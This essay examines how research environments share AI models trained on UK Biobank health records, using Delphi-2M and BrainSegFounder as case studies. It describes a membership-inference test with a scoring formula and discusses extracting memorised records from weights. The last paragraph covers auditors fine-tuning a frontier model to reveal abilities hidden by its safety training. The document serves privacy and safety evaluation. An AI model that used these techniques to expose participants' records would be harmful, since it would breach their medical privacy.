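When researchers train an AI model on a biobank's records, the questions of how to share data and how to share weights overlap, because the weights are a scientific result that may also contain some of the records. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee was worried that someone could prompt a trained model to reproduce records, and asked for a faster review of the risk. It also wanted the review to consider whether recent models such as Anthropic's Mythos make it easier to identify participants using information about rare diseases and social media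 posts.

Someone could also test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, much as Homer and colleagues tested for a person's DNA in a pool. They would compare the probability that the trained model gives to the record with the probability from a similar model trained on other people:

S = log p(record) − log p_ref(record)

A high S suggests that the model has seen the record before. The attacker would already need to have the record, but if everyone in the training data had the same disease, the result could still reveal that the person has it. Anyone with the weights can run this test as often as they like, whereas the operator of a hosted model can limit queries or withhold the probabilities.

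Research environments have responded with very different rules. In December 2025 UK LLC let researchers ask to bring AI models into its environment but not take them out. By May 2026 it had barred both, though it expects to relax the rule as people understand the risks better. PhysioNet, which distributes medical data, took a middle course with a set of models for analysing chest X-rays and pathology slides. It offers the weight files under "credentialed access", so users receive a copy but the files are not open to everyone.

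UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* is more permissive than UK LLC's policy. Researchers own the design of a model they train and may license it to others. They must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other approved researchers. Researchers may also share the trained model with third parties unless it can retrieve participant-level data, generate equivalent data (even synthetic data), or otherwise replace the data.

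The test is sensible, but UK Biobank asks researchers to apply it to their own models. It relied on users' judgement in the same way for exported files, and that failed. A team that has spent two years on a model wants to publish it, and few medical researchers are experts in extracting training data from weights.

#### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M, a model that predicts diseases, shows how the policy can work in practice. Its developers trained it on the medical histories of 400,000 UK Biobank participants. According to The Decoder's *delphi 2m predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*, the model takes a person's diagnoses, their age at each, and facts such as sex, weight and smoking. It estimates the rate at which each of more than 1,000 conditions, or death, could occur next.

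The model can also continue the history. It draws a random waiting time for every possible event:

t = −e^(−logit) · ln(u)

The logit is the model's score for the event, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. A higher score makes a short wait more likely. The program picks the event with the shortest wait and adds that wait to the person's age. By default, it repeats this until the person dies or reaches 85. The result is a made-up medical history for one person. UK Biobank's policy restricts models that generate synthetic participant-level data, so it seems clearly to cover Delphi-2M.

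The developers of Delphi-2M published their code, but other researchers have to get the model's weights through UK Biobank's access procedures, according to *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk* (Borfitz, 2025). Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the developers, found it "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify a participant from the weights. The restriction is a precaution, since nobody has shown that the model reveals real records.

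An outside team, Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), trained a version of the model without the original weights. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* describes how they used the public code and synthetic records of 7,144 patients, then turned their model into a program that runs in a web browser. They needed no help beyond the published documentation. Their model does not match the original's performance, which is unsurprising because it was trained on less than a fiftieth as many histories. They were able to rebuild the method from the public code, but they could not use their model to check the original's predictions.

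Their program also shows an advantage of distributing weights. Users can enter a medical history without sending it to anyone, because the model runs on their own computers. Hosting a model protects the records used to train it, but users have to send their own data to the operator. The original team also tested Delphi-2M on records of about two million people in a Danish registry without retraining it, and accuracy fell only slightly. Such tests are much easier to arrange if the model can be sent to the registry, since a national registry is unlikely to send out two million people's records.

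#### BrainSegFounder

BrainSegFounder is a family of models for outlining tumours and stroke damage on brain scans. Cox (2024) describes the approach as learning from a large collection of unlabelled images before a small labelled one. In the first stage, the models trained on scans of about 41,000 UK Biobank participants, learning to rebuild images, tell how far they had been rotated, and recognise different views of the same scan. The developers then trained the models further on smaller collections in which experts had marked tumours or stroke damage.

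The release terms for *BrainSegFounder* are on smilelab's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Under these terms, UK Biobank's material transfer agreement covers the weights, and future approved researchers may have access to them. The developers also assert that the weights contain no participant-level data and cannot be used to reconstruct a scan, but the page gives no results from an attempt to do so.

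A rough calculation partly supports the developers' statement. The version for tumours has 62.2 million weights, or about 1,500 for each UK Biobank participant in the first stage. A single input image, with 96 points along each side, has nearly 885,000 values, so the model can't have stored everybody's scans in full. It could still have memorised a few unusual ones, so someone should test the model before relying on the statement.

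The terms have also become confused as the model has spread. A second group, ilex-hub, offers a converted copy of the tumour version, *BrainSegFounder (BraTS-finetuned SwinUNETR)*, under an open-source licence that allows redistribution. It leaves out the weights from the UK Biobank stage because of the biobank's terms, and describes them as not part of the public release. Yet smilelab's page lists the file containing those weights and includes code for downloading it. Hugging Face also hosts the original tumour version for download as *model_weights_BRATS-finetune.pt* (256 MB).

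Leaving out the first file may not solve the problem. The tumour version was built on a model that had learned from UK Biobank's participants, and further training does not necessarily erase everything learned earlier. If UK Biobank later decided that the weights were unsafe, it could ask smilelab to remove them, but it would have the same trouble with everyone else's copies as it had with the records on GitHub.

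Keeping large models inside the secure environment would avoid this problem. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model there and take out only new knowledge, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Doctors and other scientists can check a finding like that, whereas a model file of several gigabytes may contain patient data that nobody can see. This rule works well when researchers use a model to make a discovery, but less well when the model itself is the useful product. For example, a hospital that wants to use a model to outline tumours needs the model itself.

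### Choosing between weights, hosted internals and prompting

No form of access is best for every model, or even for every study of the same model. These are the conditions that the two fields' experience seems to favour:

| Condition | Share the weights | Host the model and open its internals | Allow prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study needs | Any change to the model, or data that can't leave the researcher's site | Activations, gradients or fine-tuning | Only answers |
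| Harm if copies spread | Small, or similar weights are already public | Serious, or the weights may contain personal records | Serious, and internal values might help someone rebuild the model |
| Repeating the study later | Anyone with the file can do it | Possible if the operator keeps the old version | Possible if the operator keeps the old version |
| What can go wrong | Nobody can recall the copies | The operator can exclude critics or close the service | Auditors may miss behaviour that the answers don't show |

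A doctor should be able to find out how often Delphi-2M predicts heart attacks correctly by prompting it, but repeating one of the developers' own studies of how the model works would require more than prompting.

Delphi-2M represents each disease as a list of numbers. In that interpretability study, the developers used a method called UMAP to turn these lists into a map, on which diseases with similar numbers appear close together. Diseases from the same chapter of the international classification formed clusters, although the developers had not given the model the chapters. Severe conditions such as heart attacks were close to the point for death.

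Hosted internals suit this study best. A researcher could send a program to the platform and get back a map with one point per disease, which a reviewer could release because none of the points represents a person. The researcher could also map which earlier diagnoses the model gives most weight to across a group of patients, but any such map of a single participant would have to stay on the platform. Researchers would not need to download the weights, as long as UK Biobank kept that version of the model and let critics as well as the developers' colleagues study it. They could investigate, for example, the developers' finding that the model had learned to infer whether a diagnosis came from a hospital or a family doctor, which could make it less reliable elsewhere.

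Now suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune BrainSegFounder on 300 of its own patients' scans. It would start with the existing weights, θ, and repeatedly adjust them:

new θ = θ − η∇L

L measures how far the model's outlines are from the ones the hospital's experts drew, ∇L is its gradient, and η sets the size of each step. Prompting can't adjust the weights this way. Hosted fine-tuning could, but the hospital would have to upload its patients' scans. The law might forbid that, and UK Biobank's planned limits on uploads could make it difficult.

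Sending the weights to the hospital makes more sense here. The file would take about two seconds to download, and a model that outlines tumours is of little use to a criminal. The main danger is that the model has memorised some participants' scans, so an independent team should first try to extract them. If the team recovered any, the hospital should get a version trained without those scans, or use the model inside the platform with whatever scans it is allowed to bring.

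The answer would be different for an auditor who wanted to fine-tune GPT-6 Astra to see which abilities its safety training hides. The method is much the same, but publishing the weights would give everyone the hacking skills the auditor was trying to measure. OpenAI should instead keep the model on its own machines and let the auditor fine-tune it there, without the usual filter on training examples.
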